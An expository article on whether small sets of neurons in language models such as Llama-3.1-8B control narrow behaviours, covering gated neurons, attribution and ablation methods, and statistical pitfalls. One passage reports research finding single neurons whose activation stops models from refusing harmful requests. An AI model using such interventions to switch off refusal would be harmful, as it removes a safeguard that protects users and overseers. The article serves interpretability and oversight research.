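# Whether Small Sets of Neurons Control Narrow Behaviours in Language Models

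## What it means for a few neurons to control a behaviour

The neuron is the smallest part of a language model that researchers usually study. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta used in several of the main experiments, has about 459,000 of them. Some researchers report that a handful of neurons can control a narrow behaviour, meaning one with clear boundaries that a program can score automatically. These behaviours range from verb agreement to addition, and older work on "knowledge neurons" made a similar claim about single facts. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) identifies six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that make the model favour words beginning with a vowel after "an". The model normally continues "Diagnostic services play an" with "essential", but without the six neurons its first choice is "crucial".

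If small controlling sets are common, people could monitor or change a behaviour through a few numbers. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) say they want explanations at this level to help oversee AI systems. Whether small sets of neurons control narrow behaviours depends a good deal on what "control" means, and that depends on what a neuron does.

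### From a token to a neuron's output

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. A stack of layers then adds to each vector, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. The layers do this through two kinds of component, attention and the MLP, or feed-forward layer. Attention consists of parallel units called heads and carries information from one token to another. In "the keys to the cabinet are", for instance, it can carry information from "keys" to the point where the model predicts the verb. The MLP contains the neurons and works on one token at a time. After the last layer, the model compares the final vector with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary. A closer match gives a token a higher score, and the scores determine the probabilities of the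 next token.

Most recent models use a gated MLP. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, write the version in Llama-3.1-8B as

MLP(h) = (SiLU(W_gate h) ⊙ W_up h) W_down

where h is the residual stream for one token after a rescaling step called normalisation, the three W's are matrices of learned weights, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. SiLU is the function z / (1 + e^(−z)). It leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and flattens large negative ones to nearly zero.

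The formula describes a whole layer. A single neuron consists of one row from each matrix: a gate vector g, an up vector u and a down vector d. Its activation is the number SiLU(g·h) × (u·h), and the neuron adds that number times d to the residual stream. The vector d is fixed after training, so it is the neuron's write direction.

As an example with three-dimensional vectors, let h = (2, 1, −1), g = (1, 1, 1), u = (1, 0, −1) and d = (0, 0.5, −1). The gate product g·h is 2, and SiLU(2) is about 1.76. The up product u·h is 3. The activation is 1.76 × 3 = 5.28, so the neuron adds 5.28 × (0, 0.5, −1) = (0, 2.64, −5.28). Suppose the stored vector for "apple" is (0, 1, 0) and the one for "pear" is (0, 0, 1). Ignoring the final normalisation, the neuron directly raises the score of "apple" by 2.64 and lowers that of "pear" by 5.28. It may have further effects through later layers, which take the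 altered stream as input.

The same neuron can also favour "pear". If h is (0, 1, 1), the gate product is still 2 but the up product is −1, so the activation is −1.76. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out this sign change in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, along with a subtler one. A slightly negative gate product gives a slightly negative SiLU value (SiLU(−1) is about −0.27), so a neuron whose gate looks closed can still write a little, with its usual sign reversed. Instructions to "activate" a neuron therefore need to specify the sign and size of the activation.

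The word "gate" can mislead here because it has two meanings. The gate vector is part of the architecture, and every neuron in a gated MLP has one, whatever the neuron's function. Behavioural gating is an empirical claim that a particular set of neurons controls whether a particular behaviour occurs. Neither implies the other. For example, MLP neurons in the Pythia models, an open family that researchers often use to study training, have no built-in gate, but Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, traced most of verb agreement in one of these models to 18 neurons and a single attention head.

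### The parts of the claim

"A few neurons control this behaviour" bundles together at least six assertions, and each can be false while others are true.

The set has to be small, but whether it counts as small depends on what it is compared with. The six "an" neurons sit in layers that hold 86,016 neurons in total. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) describes a relatively small arithmetic circuit, with roughly 100 to 500 neurons in each layer for addition and subtraction. Both sets are small fractions of a model, but the arithmetic circuit has far more than a handful of neurons.

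The set should be selective, meaning its neurons respond much more strongly when the behaviour or its trigger is present. Selectivity is a correlation, so it is weak evidence of control. A neuron's write direction can also mislead. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) had models judge statements true or false, and looked for components whose write directions favour or suppress words for truth and falsity. Some of these components had no effect on the verdict, and others pushed against it.

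Necessity and sufficiency are causal claims, and researchers test them by ablating neurons. To ablate a neuron is to replace its activation with zero, an average, or a value from another text. A set is necessary if the behaviour fails when researchers ablate it, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when they keep the set and ablate a stated group of other neurons. Nobody has found a handful of neurons that does grammar or arithmetic alone. Shilov and colleagues kept their six neurons, plus four that are important on a large share of all prompts, and ablated only the other neurons in the same six layers. The arithmetic result likewise leaves attention and the earlier layers intact.

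Neuroscientists use the word "sufficiency" differently. Jones and Kording (2019), in *Quantifying the role of neurons for behavior is a mediation question*, list three common tests of a neuron's role. The test of sufficiency is whether the behaviour happens when someone activates the neurons. In language models it is better to treat this as a separate property, the ability to switch a behaviour on or off, because a set of neurons could keep a behaviour going when the neurons around it are silenced and still fail to start that behaviour in an unsuitable context.

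Control also requires specificity, meaning that an intervention on the set should change the target behaviour and leave others alone. Without specificity, "control" means very little. For example, cutting a car's fuel line stops the car from turning left, but the fuel line doesn't control steering, because cutting it stops the car from moving at all.

### Deciding and computing

Even a set that passes all of these tests could either carry out the behaviour itself or affect which behaviour other parts of the model carry out, which is behavioural gating in the strict sense. *Leverage Is Not Reach* (Liu, 2026) reports a neuron in layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B that makes the model multiply instead of add when pushed strongly enough along its write direction. A single neuron is very unlikely to be computing the products, so the natural reading is that it affects which operation runs and other parts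 of the model then carry that operation out.

The 28 neurons that Feucht and colleagues found one layer earlier in the same model carry out addition. They fall into groups, and each group tracks the sum in a repeating cycle of a given length, such as 2, 5 or 10. Two neurons handle the cycle of length 2, which tracks whether the sum is odd or even. When Feucht and colleagues ablated just those two, the model still added but less precisely, as probability moved from the right answer to its neighbours of the wrong parity.

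Intervening on a deciding neuron should therefore change the kind of answer the model gives, while intervening on a computing neuron should give a worse or different answer of the same kind. This distinction is not always clear, because a task as short as choosing a word that fits after "an" may involve no separate decision. Verb agreement has more structure. Yao and colleagues divide it into recognising the subject's number, carrying that information to the verb's position, and favouring the matching verb form. A neuron could be necessary for any of these steps without deciding whether agreement takes place.

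### Why a small set would be surprising

The main reason to doubt the claim is that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to unrelated things. In the best-known example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Early evidence from language models was also discouraging. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, cites an attempt to have GPT-4 write a short explanation for each of some 307,000 neurons in the older model GPT-2. Only 5,203 of the explanations captured more than half of the variation in their neuron's activity. If a neuron that helps with "an" also responds to chess notation, removing it will probably affect how the model handles chess notation too.

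The most influential explanation is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) sets out in detail. The hypothesis is that a network represents more features than it has neurons, where a feature is a property of the input such as "this noun is plural". Each feature gets its own direction, a pattern of activity across many neurons. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at exact right angles to each other, but for many more that are nearly at right angles. Because these directions overlap slightly, one active feature makes others look slightly active, which is called interference. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to compress features into fewer dimensions and then recover them. When the features were always present, the networks kept the most important ones and did not represent the rest. As the features became rarer, the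 networks stored extra ones, at first in pairs that pointed in opposite directions along one line. This works because two rare features seldom occur together and a nonlinear function can filter out small errors.

Those were toy networks, and Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear which findings would generalise to real ones. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) and *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata) have since disputed that neurons mix features this much.

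Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, as the Alignment Forum essay explains. For example, two neurons might represent "plural" as the pattern (1, 1) and "past tense" as (1, −1). There are as many neurons as features, yet both neurons respond to both features. Ablating the first neuron while "plural" is active changes (1, 1) to (0, 1), which is half of "plural" plus half of the opposite of "past tense". The ablation therefore weakens the target feature and disturbs an unrelated one.

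SiLU also gives us a reason to expect some features to line up with single neurons. It acts on each neuron separately, so the neurons' axes differ from any other set of axes in the same space. Elhage and colleagues call this a privileged basis, which makes alignment possible but doesn't guarantee it. When Arora and colleagues looked for the components behind verb agreement, the sets of neuron activations they found were about 100 times smaller than the sets they found in the MLP's output, where the neurons' contributions have already mixed.

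### Rival accounts

A behaviour can instead be spread over many neurons that each contribute a little. Yao and colleagues found this in their own models early in training, when a diffuse collection of neurons handled agreement. The collection later shrank while accuracy stayed roughly level, so we can't tell from a model's good performance how many neurons produce it.

The behaviour may also depend on a direction spread across many neurons. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey of the field, warns that causally relevant features need not align with neurons, and *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) describes the relation between neurons and concepts as many-to-many. If 1,000 neurons contribute equally to a direction, ablating ten removes 1% of the signal. However, a behaviour can depend on a direction and still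 be controlled by a small set of neurons. Feucht and colleagues started from a group of directions in the residual stream that carried the sum, and found that few neurons wrote strongly to those directions.

Many neurons might instead be interchangeable. The clearest case involves attention heads. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) discuss how GPT-2-small completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The correct name leads the wrong one by a score of 2.57. Ablating the three heads that mainly supply the correct name changes this lead by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Ablating all eleven does 1.9 times as much damage as their separate effects would suggest. Something similar can happen within a small set, since removing any one of the six "an" neurons barely matters. Ahmad and colleagues explain apparent backups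 differently. In their experiments, many components already counteracted the model's verdict before any ablation, in proportion to the signal from one or two central neurons. Ablating those neurons also removed this counteracting effect, so part of the behaviour survived even though no backup had switched on.

An intervention may change a behaviour merely because it damages the model. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) masked three units in a 70-billion-parameter model and asked it for the capital of France. The probability of "Paris" was 0.74 with one unit masked, 0.46 with two and 0.000005 with all three. Qin and colleagues, who define a neuron more broadly than this section does, were looking for units whose loss ruins a model's language altogether, but a test of that question alone could have made the three units look specific to French geography. Activating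 neurons carries the same risk. Liu found that activation can be too weak to have any effect, strong enough to switch a behaviour, or so strong that the text degenerates into repetition.

The accounts make different predictions:

| Account | If researchers remove a few neurons | If researchers activate a few neurons |
|---|---|---|
| A small set controls the behaviour | The behaviour fails and other abilities survive | Deciding neurons switch the behaviour; computing neurons alter its result |
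| Many neurons each contribute a little | Little changes, and losses grow gradually as more neurons go | Little changes at ordinary activation values |
| A shared direction controls it | Little changes, or unrelated behaviours weaken too | Little changes, unless the neurons happen to write along that direction |
| Many neurons are interchangeable | Little changes until the substitutes go as well | Any of several neurons may produce the behaviour |
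| The intervention damages the model | The behaviour fails along with much else | The text becomes repetitive or incoherent |

No single result distinguishes all five accounts. If removing neurons has no effect, that fits three of the rival accounts. If removing them destroys the behaviour, that fits both control and general damage until someone checks other tasks. Triggering the behaviour by activating a neuron doesn't settle the question either. Liu's intervention adds a multiple of the neuron's write direction to the residual stream, which is equivalent to setting the neuron in most of the models Liu studied. A large enough push might therefore work because the direction matters, even if the neuron seldom pushes that far in ordinary use.

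## Evidence from activity and attribution: how candidate neurons are chosen

Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 neurons, with 14,336 in each of its 32 layers. Researchers could ablate them one at a time, but not in every combination, since there are about 10^31 possible sets of six. They therefore rank neurons with a score that takes little compute, then intervene only on those ranked highest. Interventions can't confirm the role of neurons that were never tested, so a poor score can make a concentrated behaviour look spread across many neurons. A search through this many neurons will also turn up some that look striking, whatever the behaviour is.

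### Comparing activations

The simplest score compares a neuron's activation on two sets of prompts:

contrast = mean activation with the behaviour − mean activation without it

Liu ranks neurons by the absolute value of this difference, because a neuron's activation can fall as well as rise with a behaviour. The method needs only ordinary runs of the model. It favours neurons whose activations vary a lot in general, but researchers can correct for this by dividing each difference by the neuron's standard deviation. It also misses neurons that are necessary but equally active in both sets. For example, a neuron that helps after any article shows no difference between "a" and "an".

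A neuron is selective if its activity differs greatly between two sets of prompts, but this does not prove that it causes the behaviour. Prompts that end in "an" differ from prompts that end in "a" in their last token, so any neuron that responds differently to those tokens will be selective, whatever the model uses it for. Other selective neurons may respond to a result that earlier layers have already computed, or produce output that later layers do not use.

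In a study of refusal, Liu ranked 301,056 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B by their contrast between harmful and harmless requests. Six neurons that could each stop the model from refusing were all in the top fifty. However, the neuron with the largest contrast did not control refusal, since pushing it never changed the refusals without making the text incoherent. Thirteen of eighteen other high-scoring neurons failed for similar reasons. The six high ranks are also weaker evidence for the method than they appear, because Liu had found five of those neurons by contrast.

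### Estimating a neuron's effect with gradients

Attribution scores take account of the output as well. Shilov and colleagues use one of the simplest, activation times gradient:

score = | h × ∂ log p(ŷ) / ∂h |

Here h is the neuron's activation at the end of the prompt and ŷ is the token the model ranks first. The gradient is the rate at which the log probability of ŷ changes when h changes slightly. Multiplying it by h gives a linear estimate of the effect of setting the neuron to zero. If h is 2 and the gradient is 0.3, setting the neuron to zero should lower the log probability by about 0.6. One run of the model and one backward pass, which computes the gradients, give the scores for every neuron. The absolute value discards the sign, so a neuron that opposes the prediction can score as highly as one that supports it.

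The estimate is inaccurate when the true relationship is nonlinear. Suppose two neurons each have an activation of 1, and the correct verb's score equals their sum, up to a maximum of 1. The sum is 2, so a small change in either neuron has no effect, and both get an attribution score of zero. Yet ablating both would lower the verb's score from 1 to 0. Redundant sets like the six "an" neurons could in principle cause this problem, although activation times gradient did find those six.

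Integrated gradients reduces the problem by averaging the gradient along a path. Arora and colleagues paired each prompt x with a counterfactual x′, such as "The parents" with "The parent", and computed

score = (h(x) − h(x′)) × average of ∂m/∂h as h moves from h(x′) to h(x)

where m is the score of the right verb minus the score of the wrong one. In the two-neuron example, let both activations rise together from 0 to 1. The gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so each neuron gets 0.5, and the two scores add up to the true joint effect. If each neuron moved alone while the other stayed at 1, both would get zero again. Separate paths would also cost more than simply ablating every neuron, so practical versions move many neurons together. Arora and colleagues approximated the average with ten backward passes, and they describe the method as noisy in deep models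 and expensive to compute accurately.

They had more success with relevance patching, or RelP, which needs one backward pass:

score = (h(x) − h(x′)) × ∂m_simplified / ∂h

The simplified model gives the same output as the real one on the given prompt, but its gradients treat three quantities as constants: the attention weights, the divisor in each normalisation step, and the fraction of its input that SiLU lets through. In the two-neuron example, the cap lets through half of the sum. Holding that fraction constant gives each neuron a gradient of 0.5 and a score of 0.5, which matches integrated gradients with much less computation.

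Gated neurons need one more correction. The neuron in the earlier worked example had a gate product of 2 and an up product of 3, so with SiLU's fraction fixed at 0.88 its activation is 0.88 × 2 × 3 = 5.28. Because both products depend on the input, an ordinary gradient calculation credits each with the full 5.28, for a total of about 10.6. RelP halves the gradient at this multiplication so that the total credit matches the activation.

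When the attention weights are held constant, a neuron's score leaves out its effect on which tokens later attention heads attend to. And if a neuron has the same activation on x and x′, both integrated gradients and RelP give it a score of exactly zero, however much the behaviour depends on it. Arora and colleagues also ran versions that replace h(x′) with zero, which avoids this second problem and doesn't require paired prompts.

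In a test of verb agreement, Arora and colleagues set all MLP neurons to their averages except about 200 chosen by RelP. The model kept nearly all of its preference for the right verb. Integrated gradients needed more neurons to achieve this. RelP's advantage may not be general, since it only tied with a simpler gradient method on a benchmark that scores attention heads and whole MLPs. Both methods had an average error of 0.08, compared with 0.74 for random choice.

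### Starting from a subspace

Feucht and colleagues found their 28 addition neurons by starting from a subspace, the small group of directions in the residual stream that carries the sum. The search for the subspace copies the part of the stream inside a candidate subspace from one prompt to another, and adjusts the subspace until the copying changes the model's answers in the expected way. The next step is to pick neurons whose write directions align with the result. A natural measure for a write direction d is

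alignment = length of the part of d inside the subspace ÷ length of d

An alignment of 1 means the neuron writes only into the subspace. The residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 dimensions, so a random direction has an alignment of about 0.05 with a ten-dimensional subspace. Strong alignment is therefore unlikely to arise by chance.

The measure uses only fixed weights, so it doesn't show that the neuron is ever active on the relevant prompts. It also misses neurons that work indirectly, by writing something that later layers convert into the relevant signal. Liu reports two refusal neurons of this kind in Qwen models. Their write directions have cosines of 0.04 and 0.02 with the direction associated with refusal, no higher than those between random pairs of directions.

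### How well the scores do

Shilov and colleagues tested how well activation times gradient picks out the neurons that Feucht and colleagues had identified. For each of four kinds of question, they averaged the score over 256 prompts and took the 40 highest-scoring neurons in layer 18. Each set of 40 included most of the neurons identified for that kind of question: 17 of 28 for plain addition (60.7%), 20 of 26 for hours, 13 of 16 for months and 14 of 15 for weekdays (93.3%). Forty neurons picked at random from that layer would include, on average, 0.08 of the 28 addition neurons.

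Two very different methods therefore agree far more than expected by chance, but that doesn't show that either is accurate. For addition, 23 of the top 40 neurons were outside the reference set, and we can't tell from the comparison whether they are false positives or neurons that Feucht and colleagues missed. The fixed cut-off at 40 also makes it easier to recover a high percentage of a small reference set.

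In a separate experiment, Shilov and colleagues compared eight scores for choosing neurons. They used each score to pick the top five neurons per layer on a million prompts, grouped neurons that kept appearing together, and tested the groups by ablation. The figures below are the share of 852,263 prompts on which at least one group passed the ablation test.

| Score used to pick neurons | Prompts with a passing group |
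|---|---|
| Activation × gradient of the model's top prediction | 9.94% |
| Standardised activation × the same gradient | 9.04% |
| Activation × gradient of the actual next token in the text | 8.88% |
| Activation × gradient of the margin between the top two predictions | 8.74% |
| Gradient alone | 6.31% |
| Activation × length of the write direction | 2.74% |
| Activation alone | 2.72% |
| Standardised activation alone | 2.53% |
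| Baseline: neurons shuffled between the best score's groups | 2.91% |

All five scores that use a gradient beat all three that don't by a wide margin. The activation scores fell slightly below the baseline, which is a bad result even though the baseline is demanding. It reuses neurons that activation times gradient had already picked and only scrambles the groups.

Two features of the experiment favour gradients. First, the ablation tests measure changes in the model's next-token probabilities, which is very close to what the gradient scores estimate. Second, the activation scores measure how large an activation is on a single prompt, either outright or relative to the neuron's usual level, and they don't compare prompts with and without a behaviour. Under the two unstandardised scores, a neuron with large activations on all text would rank highly on every prompt. The experiment is strong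 evidence against choosing neurons by size of activation, but it doesn't test Liu's method.

### When gradients miss the controllers

Liu's result appears to be the opposite. Liu looked for single neurons that stop Qwen2.5-3B from refusing harmful requests. Four neurons in the model were known to control refusal. The top 20 neurons by gradient included none of them, and 15 of the 20 were inert. Liu's own procedure produced a shortlist of 19 neurons that included all four. The best neuron on Liu's shortlist stopped refusals on 20 of 24 prompts, compared with 6 of 24 for the best neuron on the gradient list. In Llama-3.1-8B, the neuron that switches the model from adding to multiplying ranked last by gradient in a pool of 61.

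The four-to-nothing result is somewhat weaker evidence for the activation contrast than it appears. The winning procedure also filtered neurons by how they respond to pushes, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the contrast. Liu's known controllers were also found largely through contrasts, which makes a contrast more likely to find them again. The counts of inert neurons and stopped refusals are better evidence because they don't depend on Liu's list.

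A gradient-based score can find most of the addition neurons, as in Shilov and colleagues' experiments, and still miss the neuron that selects multiplication, because a gradient describes small changes around what the model is currently doing. Let M be the model's preference for multiplying over adding, and suppose that a push of size t along a neuron's write direction gives M = −1 + 0.25t². At t = 0 the slope is zero, so the gradient score is zero. But M reaches zero at t = 2, and any larger push makes the model multiply. Activation times gradient also gives a score of zero to any neuron with zero activation, whatever its gradient.

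Shilov and colleagues looked for neurons that support the model's current prediction, and tested them by removing them. Liu looked for neurons that could change the behaviour when pushed far from their normal activity. The addition neurons are active while the model adds, so a gradient can detect them. A neuron that switches the model to multiplication may be nearly inactive during addition, but comparing activity between two prompt sets can find it if one set contains multiplication. A gradient computed on multiplication prompts might also find it, so part of the disagreement may come from the choice of prompts rather than the choice of score, though neither paper tested this.

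The curved-response explanation doesn't cover every case. When Liu analysed pushes in the two directions separately, the refusal neurons and a language-switching neuron did show some immediate effect on the first token. The multiplication neuron is harder to detect because its effect appears only after the model has generated about eight tokens, which a gradient of the next token's probability can't capture. Curvature also isn't a good score on its own. Liu ranked 200 neurons by it in a scan of two Qwen models, and the top ones were inert. Liu makes no claim about integrated gradients, which might do better.

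### What chance can produce

Suppose that no neuron in Llama-3.1-8B is involved in some behaviour, and a researcher tests each one for a difference in activation at a significance threshold of one in a thousand. About 459 neurons will pass by chance, which is sixteen times the number of addition neurons. A researcher who picked the dozen most interpretable of these could give a convincing but false explanation of the behaviour.

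Small prompt sets make it more likely that irrelevant neurons will look like detectors by chance. With ten prompts that show the behaviour and ten that don't, there are 184,756 ways to choose ten of the twenty, so an irrelevant neuron has a 1 in 184,756 chance of being more active on every prompt with the behaviour than on every prompt without it. Among 458,752 neurons, we should expect two or three to do this by luck, or about five if we also count neurons that are less active on every prompt with the behaviour.

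The standard correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false finding below 5%, each neuron would need a p-value below about one in ten million. Using more prompts makes that achievable, but it doesn't remove differences between the prompt sets that are unrelated to the behaviour. For example, harmful requests mention weapons more often than harmless ones, so with enough prompts every neuron that responds to weapons will pass any threshold.

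Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that this kind of error is common in the field. The title refers to a neuroscience study in which researchers showed a dead salmon pictures of people in social situations while scanning its brain, and found "responsive" regions using the standard analyses of the time. The AI counterpart is a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. In a randomly initialised BERT, an older language model, Méloux and colleagues found nominally significant results for the sentiment of film reviews, which disappeared after they corrected for multiple comparisons.

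Méloux and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that read a property off a network's internal vectors, to predict sentiment from each layer of a trained BERT model. The probes beat random guessing by a large margin at every layer. The researchers then trained the same kind of probe on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. No layer of the trained model was statistically distinguishable from the copies, although the later layers came closer to a significant difference. For parts of speech, only the middle layers could be distinguished from the random copies.

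This happens because the words themselves carry much of this information, and random layers preserve a good deal of it. The same should hold for single neurons. A neuron with random weights will respond differently to "an" and "a" because their vectors differ, so an untrained model that can't write a sentence would still contain neurons selective for "an".

These experiments tested probes on whole layers, so they don't show that any particular set of neurons is an artefact. Trained networks also passed some of the tests. In one, Méloux and colleagues predicted the locations of places from the vectors for their names, and the final layers of a small Pythia model clearly beat versions with randomised layers. The critique applies most to claims that rest on selectivity. It also applies to the subspace method. Méloux and colleagues warn that a flexible enough search can find a mapping that passes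 the copying test even in a network that doesn't compute that way.

### Keeping selection apart from testing

The highest of many scores is nearly always inflated. If 458,752 irrelevant neurons had independent, normally distributed contrasts, the largest contrast would typically be more than four and a half standard errors above zero, but that neuron's expected contrast on new prompts would be zero. Researchers therefore need to measure the effect on prompts not used to select the neurons. For each of four kinds of sentence, Arora and colleagues chose neurons using 300 pairs and evaluated them on 40 others. Shilov and colleagues used ten million prompts for discovery and about ten million more for testing.

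Testing on held-out prompts helps rule out neurons selected by chance, but not neurons that respond to a quirk shared by both sets of prompts. Each set of 40 held-out pairs used the same sentence template as its corresponding 300 pairs, so a neuron that responds to the template would pass. The mixed web text that Shilov and colleagues used is a harder test in this respect.

A second comparison is with random neurons, which shows whether an intervention of that size would have the same effect anywhere. The random neurons need to be closely matched to the candidate. Shilov and colleagues ablated six random neurons and found almost no change after "an", but this is a weak test because most neurons do little on any given prompt. Liu used a closer match, comparing the multiplication neuron and the language-switching neuron each with ten random neurons from the same layer that move the residual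 stream about as far for a given push. The two controllers had a success rate of 100%, and none of the twenty random neurons produced the behaviour.

Méloux and colleagues give a formula for turning such comparisons into a p-value, the probability of a result at least this strong if only chance were at work:

p = (1 + number of random cases that do at least as well) ÷ (1 + number of random cases)

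With ten random neurons, the smallest possible p-value is 1/11, or about 0.09, so Liu's evidence for each controller rests on the size of the gap between it and the random neurons, not on the number of comparisons. The minimum is 0.048 with twenty random comparisons and 0.0099 with a hundred.

The formula is only fair if the random cases go through the same selection as the real one. The top neuron from a search of 458,752 should not be compared with ten neurons chosen without a search. One solution is to shuffle the labels that mark which prompts show the behaviour, repeat the whole search, and record the largest contrast each time. If the largest contrast in the real search exceeds those from all 100 shuffled searches, p is 1/101 and needs no further correction for the number of neurons.

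Comparisons between selection methods also need a target that none of the competing methods helped to choose. The arithmetic neurons come closest to meeting this requirement, because Feucht and colleagues found them through a subspace rather than attribution scores or activation contrasts. Shilov and colleagues report results for activation times gradient on that target, but neither they nor Liu reports results for an activation contrast.

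## Evidence from removal: tests of necessity and sufficiency

The most direct test of a candidate neuron is to ablate it and see whether the behaviour persists. The result can depend heavily on the value that replaces the neuron's activation.

### Choosing a replacement value

Zero ablation sets the neuron's activation to 0. Mean ablation replaces it with its average over a set of prompts, and resample ablation replaces it with its value on another prompt.

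Zeroing neurons and replacing their activations can lead to opposite conclusions about the same neurons. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gave a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, ten questions about capital cities, each with two options such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm". Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the model's margin (the right letter's score minus the wrong letter's) by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons, the usual control, did almost nothing. However, replacing the selected neurons' activations with values from other capital questions also did almost nothing. These activations were typically about 2.5 in size and varied by only about 0.12 between questions. The model relied on a steady signal from these neurons, but Yavuz found no sign that the signal carried information about Paris in particular.

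According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies across the chosen prompts. This is useful for studying how a model picks Paris over Stockholm, but it can hide a neuron that controls whether a behaviour happens at all. For example, a neuron that responds strongly to "an" will have a similar activation on every prompt that ends in "an". If the average comes only from such prompts, mean ablation barely changes the neuron's activation, so the neuron looks unnecessary. If the average comes from ordinary text, where few tokens are "an", mean ablation removes the signal.

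An average can also be a value that the neuron never takes. If a neuron is at 0 on half of the prompts and at 4 on the other half, mean ablation sets it to 2. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama therefore suggest using the neuron's most common value, which they call peak ablation. They tested the methods on units inside attention heads, not on MLP neurons. Ablating a random half of these units in Mistral 7B lowered its next-token accuracy from 60% to 51% with peak ablation, 50% with mean ablation and 48% with zero ablation. Resampling from random text lowered it to between 18% and 27%. A resampled value brings in information from the other prompt, which can push later layers towards wrong predictions. Individual draws also vary a lot, so McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) used 15 alternative prompts for each ablation in *The Hydra Effect*.

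Pochinkov and colleagues divide the damage from any ablation into the loss of the neuron's information and the noise that the new value adds. The noise matters because an ablation can create a combination of activations that no input would produce. Rushing and Nanda (2024) point out in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* that the model was never trained on such states, so its response may tell us little about how it normally works. They advise against zero ablation in particular, because it changes the size of the residual stream the most.

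Ablation can put a model in unnatural states, which usually harm performance. This extra harm makes a set of neurons look more important than it is in a necessity test, but less likely to pass a sufficiency test. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) defends mean ablation on similar grounds, arguing that implausible activations should hurt performance much more often than they help, so they are unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is. This argument doesn't cover constant signals, which mean ablation leaves in place and which may produce part of the behaviour credited to the set. Zero ablation removes those signals too, so passing a sufficiency test under zero ablation is fairly strong evidence, and stronger than losing the behaviour when the set itself is zero-ablated.

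### Scoring the damage

Shilov and colleagues use zero ablation and score its effect with the KL divergence. If p is the model's original probability for each possible next token and q is the probability after the intervention, then

KL = sum over all tokens of p × log(p / q)

KL divergence is the average of log(p / q), weighted by p, where p is a token's probability before the removal and q is its probability after. With natural logarithms, the usual choice, e^KL is the factor by which tokens became less likely, as a geometric average with the same weights. A KL of 0.7 means that tokens became about half as likely on this average, and a KL of 0.2 means that they lost about 18% of their probability.

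To test a set of neurons on a prompt, Shilov and colleagues choose some or all of the layers that contain members of the set, and run three interventions in those layers:

| Test | Neurons set to zero in the chosen layers | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | The set | KL of at least 0.7 |
| Sufficiency | All except the set and the "always on" neurons | KL of at most 0.2 |
| Layer necessity | All except the "always on" neurons | KL of at least 0.7 |

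The "always on" neurons are 17 neurons that rank among the most important in their layers on more than 20% of prompts. The layer test is needed because some layers hardly matter on some prompts. If the chosen layers don't affect a prediction, any set of neurons in them, even an empty one, would pass the sufficiency test. A set must pass all three tests with the same choice of layers, but any of several choices will do, which makes passing somewhat easier.

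KL divergence compares probabilities across all possible next tokens, so it doesn't isolate one behaviour. Switching from "essential" to "integral" after "an" could produce a large KL divergence even though both words are grammatical there. Researchers still have to check which words changed.

Studies of circuits, meaning sets of components that together produce a behaviour, usually score the behaviour itself. Arora and colleagues use m, the margin of the right verb over the wrong one, to compute two ratios:

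faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with nothing) ÷ (m of the full model − m with nothing)

completeness = (m with everything but the circuit − m with nothing) ÷ (m of the full model − m with nothing)

"Nothing" here means the model with every candidate component set to its mean. Suppose the full model has a margin of 4.0, which falls to 0.5 with all of those components ablated. If the circuit alone gives 3.65, its faithfulness is (3.65 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.9. If everything except the circuit gives 0.85, completeness is (0.85 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.1. A perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness, so low completeness is good, despite the name. Faithfulness measures sufficiency, and completeness measures necessity. Both ratios use margins averaged over all prompts, so a circuit that overshoots on some prompts and fails on others can still get a perfect score.

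Neither ratio accounts for the damage that removing any equally large set would do. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, subtract it:

necessity = (accuracy without a random set of the same size − accuracy without the circuit) ÷ accuracy of the full model

If a model scores 90% when intact, 80% without a random set of components and 35% without the circuit, the circuit's necessity is (80 − 35) / 90 = 0.5. The experiments used zero ablation, and repeating them with mean ablation led to the same conclusions.

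### Six neurons after "an"

The six "an" neurons in Llama-3.1-8B are the clearest case of a small set that passes both kinds of test. They are in layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14. Shilov and colleagues sampled 8,000 prompts that end in the article "an", whether or not the neurons had passed the tests on them. The model's most likely next token had an average probability of 0.57. The researchers then intervened in the six layers, which together contain 86,016 neurons, including four that are "always on".

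| Neurons left active in the six layers | Median KL | Average change in the favourite token's probability |
|---|---|---|
| All except the six | 4.99 | 0.42 |
| Only the four "always on" neurons | 3.15 | 0.38 |
| Only the six and the four "always on" neurons | 0.053 | 0.08 |

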